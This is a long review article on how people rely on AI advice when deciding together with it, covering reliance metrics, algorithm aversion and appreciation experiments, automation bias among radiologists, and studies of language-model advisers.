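# Misplaced trust in AI and in human judgement when people and AI decide together

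## How a person and an AI reach one decision

In human-AI decision-making, a person and an AI system answer one question together, such as whether a scan shows cancer, whether a bank should grant a loan, or whether a forum message is hate speech. The pair is called a hybrid system. Usually the AI suggests an answer and the person makes the final decision. *AI, Meet Human* (Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues, 2024), a survey of hybrid systems, uses the forum as its running example. There are so many messages that software has to do most of the sorting, but it makes mistakes when messages are ironic or context is missing, so human moderators work alongside it.

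Pairing a person with an AI makes sense if they make different mistakes. A person who knows when to listen to the AI could then make better decisions than either would alone. But knowing when to listen is hard. The person can follow the AI when it is wrong, which is misplaced trust in the AI, or overrule it when it is right, which is misplaced trust in their own judgement.

### Answer, advice, answer

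Much of the evidence about these two errors comes from one experimental design, the judge-advisor system, which psychologists developed to study how people take advice from other people. The "judge" makes the decision and the "advisor" offers an opinion on it. In the AI version, the participant answers a case alone, sees the AI's answer, and then answers again. The second answer is the final decision.

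Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) ran a typical experiment of this kind, reported in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*. Each of 200 people recruited online read 16 hotel reviews and judged whether each was genuine or made up by a paid writer. For each review, participants first read the text without AI advice, chose an answer and rated their confidence in it on a seven-point scale. They then saw the AI's prediction, and half of them also saw which words had influenced it. They could keep or change their answer, and they rated their confidence again. Participants earned a fixed fee plus 12 cents for each correct decision. They got no feedback on their performance during the 16 reviews.

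The AI was a simple text classifier with an accuracy of 86%, but the researchers picked the 16 reviews so that it was right on eight and wrong on eight. This was reasonable, because at 86% accuracy a participant would have seen only about two wrong recommendations, too few to learn much about how she handles them. But it made the study less realistic. A participant who grew suspicious of the advice had good reason to, given the reviews she saw, but she would have underestimated the classifier's overall accuracy.

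The design depends on the participant's first answer. If her final answer is correct and matches the AI's, only her first answer shows whether the AI changed her mind or confirmed what she already thought. The same is true when her final answer is wrong. Schemmer and colleagues point out that it makes an ethical difference whether an AI led someone to abandon a correct diagnosis or that person would have got it wrong anyway.

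Researchers have also used this two-step procedure with newer systems. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024), the adviser was a large language model. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people relied on AI appropriately, and 20 of them used some version of the procedure.

### Advice from the start, and no advice at all

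Outside the laboratory, people rarely write down their own answer before seeing the AI's recommendation, which is already on the screen when they open the file. Researchers call this the concurrent arrangement, as opposed to the sequential one above. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, prefer to study it because it is closer to how many real decisions happen. Their other reason is that asking people for a first answer may change the result, because people tend to anchor on it. If that anchoring is strong, the sequential experiment would make people look more stubborn than they are at work.

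In the concurrent arrangement, the person gives no first answer, so the researcher cannot see what the person would have decided alone. The researcher has to estimate that decision, either from a separate group that works without AI or from a statistical model of how people decide.

In delegation, each case goes to one party, who decides it alone, without advice from the other. A forum could let its software handle the messages it classifies with high confidence and send the rest to a moderator, who would never see the software's guess. Since neither party weighs the other's opinion, a party misplaces trust when it keeps a case the other would have got right, or hands over a case it would have got right itself. Punzi and colleagues distinguish delegation from human oversight, where the machine always answers first and the person accepts or rejects the result. They also describe more ambitious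 systems in which the person and the machine correct each other's reasoning over several rounds.

### Trust is an attitude, reliance is an act

People use "trust" and "reliance" interchangeably, and researchers have often done so too. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish them. They take their definition of trust from John Lee and Katrina See's *Trust in Automation* (2004), where it is the attitude that somebody or something will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is what a person observably does with the advice. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) makes the same distinction, between being willing to accept vulnerability and acting on advice.

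Trust and reliance can each occur without the other. Schemmer and colleagues give the example of a customer who does not trust a bank adviser but follows the adviser's suggestion because it still looks like the best option available. A customer can also trust an adviser in general and reject one particular recommendation. Schoeffer and colleagues conclude that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance, since time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect what people do.

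People can make two errors in relying on AI. Over-reliance is following its advice when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting its advice when it is right. Appropriate reliance means following correct advice, rejecting wrong advice, and being able to tell them apart. A person who accepts everything from a very accurate AI will mostly follow correct advice but, as Raees and Papangelis note, is only complying.

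A person or an AI is well calibrated when their stated confidence matches how often they are right, so about 80% of the answers they give with 80% confidence are correct. Calibration is different from accuracy. Someone who predicts every coin toss with 50% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but their predictions are no better than guesses.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) defines augmentation as a person and an AI together doing better than the person alone, and synergy as the pair doing better than either one alone. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) estimates that, on average, pairs fall short of synergy by about a third of a standard deviation. Augmentation can still be worth having where law, ethics or safety rules out leaving the decision to a machine. Otherwise, a pair without synergy is hard to justify on accuracy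 alone, because the better of the two would have done at least as well without the other.

### Weight on advice

On a yes-or-no question a person either switches to the AI's answer or does not. With numerical estimates a person can also move part of the way, and researchers measure how far:

weight on advice = (final − first) / (advice − first)

Say a shopkeeper expects 400 customers next week. An AI forecasts 500, and she settles on 430. Her weight on advice is (430 − 400) / (500 − 400) = 0.3. Had she ignored the forecast it would be 0, had she adopted it outright it would be 1, and splitting the difference gives 0.5. If the AI's forecast happens to equal her own, the denominator is zero and the case yields no weight at all. (Anyone who looks the formula up in the appendix of Raees and Papangelis should know that it stands upside down there.)

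The weight describes what she did but doesn't show whether it was wise. A weight of 0.3 was far too little if 500 customers turn up, and too much if 410 do. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) accordingly classes weight on advice as a measure of how people rely on AI, and treats whether they rely on it appropriately as a harder question.

### A hundred cases

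In an invented example, a person and an AI answer the same 100 questions, each with two possible answers. Before they confer, both are right in 60 cases, only the AI is right in 20, only the person is right in 10, and neither is right in 10. The person alone scores 70 and the AI alone scores 80. Someone who always chose the correct answer when the two disagreed would score 90. In the other 10 cases, both give the same wrong answer, so choosing between them does not help.

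Now the person sees the AI's answers and keeps their own first answer whenever the AI agrees with it. They switch to the AI's answer in 12 of the 20 cases where only the AI is right, and keep their own in 5 of the 10 cases where only they are right.

| Right before they confer | Cases | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Only the AI | 20 | 12 | 8 |
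| Only the person | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Neither | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 77 | 23 |

The pair scores 77, higher than the person's 70 but lower than the AI's 80, so there is augmentation but no synergy. The pair gets 13 fewer cases right than perfect selection would, eight because of the person's misplaced trust in themselves and five because of misplaced trust in the AI.

This person was not very good at telling right advice from wrong, following the AI in 60% of the disagreements where it was right and in 50% of those where it was wrong. Bo, Wan and Anderson divide the first rate by the second, which gives 1.2 here; a person with no discernment would get 1. Someone who switched to the AI's answer in the same share of disagreements (17 of 30) but chose them at random would be expected to score just under 76. So only a little more than one of the seven points the person gained from the AI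 came from judging when to follow it. The rest came from following the AI fairly often, since it was right more often than the person.

Two researchers could agree on everything in that table and still report it very differently, because they divide by different sets of cases. Schemmer and colleagues leave out every case where the person and the AI gave the same first answer, because they hold that confirmation doesn't test reliance. They then measure how often the person dropped a right answer for wrong advice, and how often the person kept a wrong answer despite right advice. The older convention, which Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, ignores the person's first answer. It therefore also counts the 10 cases where neither party was right as over-reliance, since the person ended up with the AI's wrong answer. The formulas in Raees and Papangelis's own appendix divide the count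 of each error by the total number of disagreements.

| Method of counting | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Schemmer and colleagues | 5 of 10 (50%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| Traditional view | 15 of 20 (75%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| Appendix of Raees and Papangelis | 5 of 30 (17%) | 8 of 30 (27%) |

The same behaviour makes over-reliance look like the overwhelming problem, slightly the worse of the two, or the smaller one, depending on the row. Of the 22 experiments in the review, ten follow the traditional view, ten follow the approach of Schemmer and colleagues, and two use a third scheme, which sorts cases by whether the technology's influence on the person helped or harmed. Readers therefore need to check the denominators before comparing over-reliance percentages from different papers.

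### Why agreement counts fall short

A simpler way to measure reliance is to count how often people end up agreeing with the AI. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) uses two such measures. The agreement fraction is the share of final answers that match the AI's, and the switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person switches to the AI's answer. Each appears in eight of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed.

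In the 100-case example, the agreement fraction is 87%: 60 cases where both were right, 10 where both were wrong, and the 17 switches. The same amount of agreement and switching could have produced a different score if the person had switched on different cases. If all 17 switches had been on cases where the AI was right, the pair would have scored 87. If 10 had been on cases where the AI was wrong and 7 on cases where it was right, the pair would have scored 67, lower than the person's score alone.

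Schoeffer and colleagues make this point with an example in which accuracy varies even more. An AI is right in seven cases out of ten, and a person follows it in seven cases out of ten. If the person follows it in the seven cases where it is right and correctly overrides it in the other three, the final accuracy is 100%. If the person instead overrides three correct recommendations, the final accuracy is 40%, even though the person still relies on the AI in 70% of cases.

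Schoeffer and colleagues' own shorthand has the same problem. They suggest that following the AI more often than it is right may be called over-reliance, and following it less often under-reliance. The person in the 100-case example follows an 80%-accurate AI 87% of the time, which would count as over-reliance. Yet eight of the 13 avoidable losses came from refusing good advice, so telling that person to trust the AI less could easily make things worse.

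### Why questionnaires fall short

The other common method is to ask people how much they trust the AI. Schemmer and colleagues had participants rate statements such as "I think I can trust the AI" from 1 to 7 at the end of the session. The average rating was almost the same for participants who saw only the AI's prediction (4.45) and those who also saw the highlighted words (4.40). But when participants had started out wrong and the AI was right, those who saw only the prediction switched to the AI's answer 29.6% of the time, compared with 38.9% for those who also saw the highlighted words. The trust ratings did not reflect this difference, though it only just reaches the usual threshold of statistical significance (p = 0.05) and so needs some caution.

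When researchers find a link between ratings and behaviour, it tends to be modest. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who scored higher on a questionnaire about trusting and intending to rely on the AI followed its recommendations more. The correlation was 0.425, so the questionnaire accounts for about 18% of the variation in behaviour (0.425 squared). People who used the underlying evidence as well as the AI's explanation tended to report lower reliance. A high score may therefore partly indicate that someone checks less, though a correlation cannot establish this.

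This finding dates back at least to the days of expert systems. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment, presented by Bauhs and Cooke in 1994, in which information about the system helped users judge how reliable it was but had little effect on whether they took its advice.

Even a questionnaire that predicted behaviour perfectly would not show whether a person relied on an AI appropriately. It yields one score for a whole session, while appropriate reliance depends on which recommendations the person followed. In their review, Raees and Papangelis also find questionnaires insufficient, because ratings of trust and confidence record how people perceive a system, and somebody can report high trust in an AI simply because it tends to agree with them. Of the 22 experiments they review, 20 include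 some subjective measure. They want researchers to stop treating such ratings as evidence that people rely on AI appropriately, but not to stop collecting them.

### When nobody can mark the answers

All of these measures, good and bad, need someone who knows the right answer. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, think that the field has forgotten how much it is assuming there. Their target is trust calibration as a goal: the programme of bringing people's trust in a system into line with how trustworthy the system really is, so that appropriate reliance follows. (This is calibration of an attitude towards a machine, as opposed to calibration of stated confidence.)

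In their hypothetical example, a hiker reaches a fork in the trail, in fog, with a thunderstorm coming. A decision tool recommends the left path because it is shorter, which is true, and the hiker takes it. The path has no trees to shelter under, the rain gets worse, and the hiker slips and suffers a head injury. By the definitions above, this was appropriate reliance, or at least the outward half of it, because the advice was correct and the hiker followed it, but few people would call it a good decision.

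Benk and Sokol use a distinction from decision theory to explain what went wrong. A problem is small-world if the options, possible outcomes and goal are all known or knowable, and large-world if some of them are not. They argue that trust calibration only makes sense in small worlds because it rests on three assumptions. First, someone must be able to tell whether the AI's output was correct. Second, the standard for judging the output must stay the same, but an AI may change what its user believes or wants. Third, the decision must already be defined so that the only question left is whether to accept the recommendation. The hiker could also have waited for the fog to lift, turned back, or called someone with more experience, but an experiment that records only "followed" or "did not follow" would not capture those options.

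In the hiking story, the tool answered "which path is shorter?" when the hiker needed to know which was safer in a storm. A critic could say the story shows only ordinary over-reliance, but that judgement requires somebody to decide that the advice should be scored by safety. Nobody standing at the fork could have looked up which path would end in an injury, either. Benk and Sokol want AI tools to help with the earlier work of settling goals, options and ways of deciding.

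Their paper is a conceptual argument that reports no experiment and offers no measure to replace reliance. They admit that it is hard to persuade people to judge a decision by its process, since most would find it absurd to call the hiker's choice a success, however carefully the hiker had deliberated. They accept that trust calibration is useful for well-defined problems but object to using it as a general-purpose framework.

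So the critique concerns how far the results generalize. It does not apply to an experiment on fake hotel reviews itself, because each review is either fake or not. Raees and Papangelis, who work within the measurement tradition, raise the related concern that the metrics come mostly from classification tasks with a fixed correct answer, while the output of generative AI often has none. Personal and moral advice is the clearest case, and *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* notes that the questions people ask when seeking it may have no objectively correct answer. For example, nobody could fill in the table of 100 cases for people who ask a chatbot whether to leave a marriage.

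## Whether people prefer an algorithm's advice to a person's

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 studies that compared human forecasters with simple formulas at predicting, for example, who would do well in their studies and who would violate parole, and found that the formulas did better. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) cites a later meta-analysis of 136 studies in which formulas outperformed people by 10% on average. Experts who heard about such results tended not to believe them. According to *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019), anecdotes about these sceptical experts led over the decades to a widely accepted belief that people distrust algorithms. If that were true in general, the main worry whenever people and AI decide together would be that people rely on the AI too little.

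The same person can show both algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation, although the two papers and their titles seem to contradict each other. Algorithm aversion means avoiding an algorithm that is more accurate than the human alternative, especially after seeing it err. Algorithm appreciation means giving advice more weight when it is labelled as an algorithm's than when the same advice is labelled as a person's. Both can occur because appreciation concerns the label on identical advice, not a choice between a better forecaster and a worse one. One paper used a statistical model and the other used mostly plain averages, which are very simple algorithms by today's standards.

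### The same advice under two labels

Logg and colleagues asked people for an answer, gave them advice, and asked again, changing only the label on the advice. In their first experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph. Everyone then saw the same advice, 163 pounds, and guessed again. Some read that an algorithm had calculated this figure from earlier participants' estimates, and the others read that it was the average of those estimates. Both descriptions were true, since taking an average is a simple algorithm.

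People who were told the advice came from an algorithm moved their answers 45% of the way towards it, compared with 30% for people who were told it came from other participants. The algorithm group's confidence also rose more. Older participants used the algorithm's advice as much as younger ones did, and people who were more comfortable with numbers used it somewhat more.

The researchers then tested matters of taste, where earlier studies had found that people trusted their friends over recommendation software. In one experiment, participants saw how ten songs had ranked on the Billboard Hot 100 in previous weeks and forecast each song's next position. In another, participants read a description of a woman called Julia or a man called Mike and saw a photograph of a possible date. They then predicted how attractive and funny Julia or Mike would find that person and how much they would enjoy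 dinner together. The advice was always an average of earlier participants' answers.

| Task | People who received advice | Weight on advice, "algorithm" | Weight on advice, "people" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body weight | 202 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Song ranks | 215 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Romantic attraction | 286 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Body weight, repeated with a single person as the human adviser | 102 | 0.50 | 0.35 |

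The gap is between 0.12 and 0.16 every time, which is a consistent result for four experiments with different tasks and slightly different wording.

The result also surprised specialists. Logg and colleagues showed the matchmaking materials to 119 researchers, recruited mainly through the mailing list of the Society for Judgment and Decision Making, and offered a $100 prize to encourage accuracy in predicting how much weight participants gave each kind of advice. On average the researchers expected human advice to get 0.14 more weight than the algorithm's, but it got 0.12 less. Senior researchers did about as badly as graduate students.

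The human advisers were other participants in online studies, so the result shows only that people prefer an algorithm's advice to that of strangers with no special knowledge, which isn't obviously a bias. Logg and colleagues accept that people may prefer a human expert to an algorithm, and cite a 2006 experiment in which people who imagined being patients followed a doctor's recommendation more often than a computer's.

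### Choosing an adviser, or choosing oneself

In the repeat of the body-weight experiment, 39 of another 52 participants (75%) chose to see the algorithm's advice rather than another person's. These participants had to compare the two advisers directly, which might have changed how they behaved.

A further experiment also tested whether people would choose an algorithm's estimate over their own. The task was to rank a US state from 1 to 50 by its number of departing airline passengers, with a bonus of up to $1 for accuracy. Before seeing any data on the state, 403 people chose which estimate would determine their bonus. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88% chose the algorithm's, compared with 66% when the alternative was their own.

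The confidence ratings help explain the drop. On a five-point scale, participants gave the algorithm an average of 3.76, themselves 2.86 and other participants 2.53. Participants cannot, on average, be better than other participants, so this looks like overconfidence, a familiar reason for overruling good advice. Many earlier studies of algorithm aversion asked people to choose between an algorithm and their own judgement. People who refused the algorithm in those studies might have distrusted algorithms, or might just have been attached to their own opinions.

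### More weight, but still too little

The man in the photograph weighed 164 pounds, and the advice was 163. A participant who first guessed 143 would move to 149 if she gave the advice a weight of 0.30, and to 152 if she gave it a weight of 0.45 because it was labelled as an algorithm's. The label helps her, but she is still 12 pounds off, whereas copying the advice would have left her one pound off.

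The participant had no way of knowing that the advice was so good. Logg and colleagues therefore ran a follow-up with 671 people in which the description of the advice indicated how much weight it deserved. One group read that its advice on a visual estimate came from a single participant, picked at random from a pool of 314. The other group read that an algorithm had produced its advice from all 314 people's estimates.

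Against one stranger who is probably about as good as you are, the sensible policy is to split the difference, which is a weight of 0.5. Against 314 people, your own guess is just one more opinion, and the weight should be close to 1. Participants gave the single stranger 0.24 and the algorithm 0.34. They fell short by 0.26 for the stranger and by 0.66 for the algorithm. (The paper prints 0.66 in a place where it is easy to mistake for the weight itself.)

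So participants gave the algorithm's advice more weight than the person's, but still less than they should have, and the shortfall was larger for the algorithm. These experiments can't show that the public trusts machines too much, which is how people sometimes read "algorithm appreciation", because the researchers did not deliberately give participants wrong advice to see whether they would follow it.

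### The national security professionals

The last main experiment compared 301 online participants with 70 people who worked in US national security, mostly as government employees or contractors. Both groups estimated the weight of the man in the photograph and gave probabilities for three events. The advice on the events came from forecasters in a public forecasting tournament and was again labelled as either human or algorithmic.

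The professionals gave advice of both kinds much less weight than the lay participants did (p < 0.001), and labelling the advice as an algorithm's did not lead them to give it more. Logg and colleagues also report that discounting the advice made the professionals' forecasts less accurate. The two groups forecast about equally well when the advice was labelled as a person's, but the lay participants did better when it was labelled as an algorithm's.

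This accuracy result has a weaker basis because it rests on three forecasts. The researchers scored them using the Brier score, which measures error from 0 (perfect) to 2 (certain and wrong).

| Event | Advice | What happened | Brier score of the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla delivers more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016 | 20% | No (76,230) | 0.08 |
| A North American or EU country, or the EU itself, imposes sanctions over a cyber attack or cyber espionage by the end of 2016 | 12% | Yes, on 29 December | 1.55 |
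| The UK invokes Article 50 before July 2017 | 54% | Yes | 0.42 |

The advice on the sanctions question was badly wrong. Someone who copied the advice on all three questions would have averaged 0.68, while someone who answered "50%" each time would have scored 0.50 (lower is better). These questions are therefore an odd test of whether following advice helps.

In Logg and colleagues' favour, the lay participants were still more accurate overall, even though the sanctions question should have hurt their scores more because they moved further towards the advice. But one event can greatly change an average of three scores. If the sanctions had come three days later, in the new year, the same 12% forecast would have scored 0.03 instead of 1.55. The statistical evidence that the label affected the two groups' accuracy differently is also weak (p = 0.042). The professionals differed from the online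 sample in other ways too, being older on average and almost all men (67 of 70). The experiment is good evidence that these professionals discounted advice, but only suggestive evidence that doing so made their forecasts less accurate.

### After people see the algorithm err

Dietvorst and colleagues studied what happens after people watch an algorithm at work. In their first study, 361 participants acted as business school admissions officers. They saw eight pieces of information, such as test scores and work experience, about each of a series of real past applicants, and forecast the percentile that student had reached among classmates. They also learned that the admissions office had a statistical model built on the same kind of data.

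Chance decided what each participant saw during a practice stage of 15 applicants:

- A control group skipped the stage.
- A "human" group made forecasts and saw how each student had really done.
- A "model" group saw the model's forecasts next to the real results.
- A "model-and-human" group made forecasts and saw both sets next to the real results.

Before making forecasts for ten more students, everyone had to choose whether their own forecasts or the model's would count for all ten. They would earn $1 for each counted forecast within five percentiles of the truth.

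Four further studies varied the task, the payment and the human alternative to the model. In all four, participants were better off choosing the model. The table shows the average error in the forecasts that counted towards participants' pay.

| Study | Participants | Task | Human rival | Model's error | Human error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 361 | Students' percentiles | Oneself | 22.1 | 26.6 |
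| 2 | 206 | Students' percentiles | Oneself | 22.6 | 28.6 |
| 3a | 410 | States' airline ranks | Oneself | 4.5 | 8.9 |
| 3b | 1,036 | States' airline ranks | Oneself | 4.3 | 8.3 |
| 4 | 354 | Students' percentiles | Another participant | 22.0 | 26.6 |

Everyone in Study 2 was in the model-and-human group. In the other four studies, people who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to bet on it than people who hadn't. This is strange, because 83% of the people in the model-and-human groups across all five studies (610 of 741) had seen the model make smaller errors on average than the person did. Even these people chose the model less often than people who had never seen its forecasts, although in Study 3a that difference could easily be chance (p = 0.11).

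Seeing a human forecaster's errors had no comparable effect. In the first study, average confidence in the model was 3.04 out of 5 in the control group and 2.49 among people who had seen it forecast. Average confidence in one's own forecasts was 2.70 in the control group and 2.47 among people who had seen their own results, which was not a statistically significant difference. Study 4 found the same pattern when the alternative to the model was a stranger's forecasts, except that people also lost some confidence in the stranger. Attachment to one's own opinion therefore cannot fully explain the pattern.

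Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people are less forgiving of an algorithm's mistakes than of a person's, but one of their own measures complicates this a little. In Study 3b, the control group expected the model to get 30 of the 50 states exactly right and expected to get 17 right themselves. The true figures were 6 and 2. Participants who had watched the model expected it to get 15 right, and those who had seen their own results expected to get 8 right themselves. Both estimates were about half the control group's, though still far too high.

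The disappointment was partly justified, since the model was much worse than people had imagined. But even after seeing the model fail, participants on average expected it to make perfect forecasts more often than they would, and many made the mistake of betting on themselves anyway. Among the people in Study 3b who rated the model as more likely than themselves to be perfect, 63% of those who had not seen it perform bet on it, compared with 55% of those who had.

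### How the two findings fit together

Participants in Logg and colleagues' experiments got no information about how the algorithm had performed. Neither did Dietvorst and colleagues' control groups, who preferred the model to the human or were indifferent between the two. The findings are therefore consistent for people who have not seen the algorithm perform. Aversion appears after people see it err. Logg and colleagues complain, with some justice, that other researchers cite Dietvorst and colleagues' 2015 paper as proof of a general distrust that it did not report.

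The starting preference varies, though. Logg and colleagues took their airline task from Study 3a. About half of the original control group chose the algorithm over themselves, compared with 66% of the new participants.

Which finding matters more in practice depends on whether people see results. A shop manager who uses a sales forecast learns every week how wrong it was, and may abandon it even if it is better than her own guess. A recruiter who rejects a candidate on software's advice never finds out how that candidate would have done. Logg and colleagues argue that for many important decisions, people never learn the outcome or have to wait years for it.

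Neither design measures whether people rely on advice appropriately. Participants in the student-forecasting studies had to choose one forecaster for all ten students, so they could not follow the model for some students and overrule it for others.

### When the task gets harder

Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021), in *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, tested whether the preference depends on how difficult the question is. In three experiments, about 1,500 participants in total estimated the number of people in photographs of crowds of 15 to 5,000. The advice came either from "an algorithm trained on 5000 images" or from the average guess of 5,000 other people. This average is a stronger alternative to the algorithm than a single stranger's guess, because averages of many people's guesses tend to be accurate.

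In the first two experiments, the advice was always the correct number. In the first, the algorithm label added about 0.11 to the weight on advice for easy photographs, and a further 0.04 for hard ones. In the second, where each participant received both kinds of advice, the label made no reliable difference for easy photographs but again added about 0.04 for hard ones. The label's extra effect on hard photographs was almost identical in all three experiments. It is small, but it contradicts an earlier study that found people relied less on algorithms as tasks got harder.

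The third experiment is more relevant to misplaced trust, because half of the advice was double the true number. People gave this bad advice less weight than good advice, with a drop of 0.11 when it came from the crowd and a little over 0.14 when it came from the algorithm. Bogert and colleagues describe this as a larger penalty for the algorithm, which fits what Dietvorst and colleagues found.

Despite the larger penalty, bad advice on an easy photograph still got about 0.06 more weight when it was labelled as coming from an algorithm rather than a crowd, going by the paper's coding of its variables. People relied on the algorithm most on hard photographs, where the same coefficients imply that they barely distinguished good advice from bad. Bad advice is harder to spot on those photographs, since anyone can see that 30 is wrong for a group of 15, but few people can tell 2,000 from 4,000.

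### Which tasks, and compared with whom

Two large meta-analyses from 2025 cover many more settings and reach conclusions that appear to differ. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 people over two decades of consumer research and found a mild average aversion to AI, about a fifth of a standard deviation. They describe this aversion as strongly dependent on context, changing quickly, and often an artefact of how researchers study it.

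Qin, Zhou and colleagues (2025) proposed in *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than a human and feel that the task does not need personal treatment. Otherwise, they prefer the human. According to MIT Sloan, the team tested this on more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants, and coders rated each setting on both conditions. Forecasting a product's sales is a typical case where people prefer the AI.

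The capability half of this rule is not very surprising, since it only means that people prefer the adviser they think is better, and they can be wrong about that. The personalisation half is more informative. It may help explain why Logg and colleagues found that people preferred an algorithm's advice even in matchmaking, since their participants were predicting a stranger's tastes rather than letting an algorithm choose their own dates.

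In medicine, people's preference depends on how accurate the AI is compared with the human. Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge reported in 2019 that people resist medical AI even when it performs better than a human. Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, re-examined data from three of those experiments, which covered skin cancer screening, emergency triage and pacemaker surgery. Participants had rated their preference on a seven-point scale, where 4 meant indifference and higher numbers favoured the AI. When the human and the AI were equally accurate, people leaned towards the human. When the AI was more accurate, they leaned towards the AI, with average ratings from 4.64 to 5.97.

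The original paper describes this as resistance because people favoured a superior human even more strongly than a superior AI. The difference is real, but someone who picks the better machine over the worse doctor is not showing algorithm aversion as defined above.

### Advisers that can argue

In the experiments so far, the advice was a number or a recommendation without reasons. A language model can give reasons and answer objections, and recent studies have tested whether people also prefer that kind of adviser to a person. None exactly replicates the older work.

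In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) let people use a live text chat with either ChatGPT-5.5 or another participant to discuss how to divide a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. The researchers told everyone which kind of adviser they had. Participants rated the language model as far more trustworthy and its advice as far more convincing, both by about 0.9 of a standard deviation.

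People donated an average of £25.80 after talking to the model, £28.30 after talking to a person, and £30.40 after getting no advice, and none of these differences was statistically significant. One likely reason is that when advisers suggested an amount, the model and the humans suggested nearly the same one, about £36. The comparison also had a problem, because only 64% of the people who chatted with a human believed their adviser was human, even though the researchers had promised that there was no deception.

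Trust and reliance can differ subtly. In the first experiment of *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support* (2025), people took longer to accept advice from an algorithm than from a person, but they agreed with both equally often. The reaction times alone would suggest an aversion to algorithms that did not appear in the decisions.

Language models show a similar split when they judge advisers. In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026), models expressed more trust in human experts than in algorithms. But when they were shown the two performing equally well overall and had to pick one, they picked the algorithm more often. This tendency was weakest in predicting heart disease, where they still chose the algorithm 53% of the time and the human 35%. The models tested include GPT-3.5 and the Llama 3 and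 Claude 3 families, which are old by now, so newer ones may behave differently.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest to the question of track records. Participants answered 30 hard reasoning questions with two options each, of which people in a pilot test got only 47% right. They then discussed five with an adviser and could change their answers. In the experiment that compared advisers, participants learned the correct answer after each conversation. They went along with a language model 83% of the time and with another human participant 65% of the time.

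Unlike the label experiments, this one did not hold the advice constant. The model and the humans argued in their own words, and the model may have argued better. In another experiment, Jones and colleagues found that a conversation with the model persuaded people much more than a one-line hint from it did, so a difference in how well the model and the humans argued could explain a good part of the gap.

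The results on track records are much like those of 2015. People relied more on an adviser with a perfect record than on one that was right only half the time, and this difference was larger for the language model than for a human. They relied heavily on the model from the first conversations and cut back only when they had evidence that it was wrong.

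## Accepting advice that is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, researchers first described it in aviation and later documented it in the use of software that helps doctors make decisions. It is one possible reason for over-reliance, but people also follow wrong advice for better reasons.

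The bias takes two forms. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong prompt, like a pilot who shuts down a healthy engine because of a false fire alarm. In an error of omission, a person misses something because the system did not flag it, like a pilot who overlooks a real fire because the alarm did not sound. Errors of commission are easier to study, since a researcher only has to give people a wrong answer and count how many follow it. Most of the experiments below do this, so there is less evidence on errors of omission.

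### Radiologists and planted errors

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast images. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating from what the radiologists believed was a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

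| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Radiologists at all levels of experience were about equally accurate when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the more experienced radiologists were much more accurate than the others, but even the very experienced ones rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly.

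Measuring the damage done by wrong suggestions requires knowing how well the same people do alone. The gap between the columns doesn't measure it, because radiologists make some of these errors without AI, and the right suggestions presumably improved the figures in the middle column.

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers assessed 20 brain scans with and without AI. On half of the scans, the AI had marked an aneurysm that was not there. Inexperienced readers rated 63.3% of these scans as unremarkable when working alone, but only 23.3% with the AI. The figure fell from 60.0% to 46.7% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63.3% for very experienced readers.

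These percentages are rough because they come from only nine readers, split into three groups. But the inexperienced readers did as well as the very experienced ones on these scans when they worked alone. So they seem to have had the skill to read the scans, but they gave up their own reading when the AI disagreed with it.

### A chatbot that is wrong half the time

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) ran a similar test with a chatbot. They used seven questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each with an obvious answer that is wrong. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people's first thought is that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

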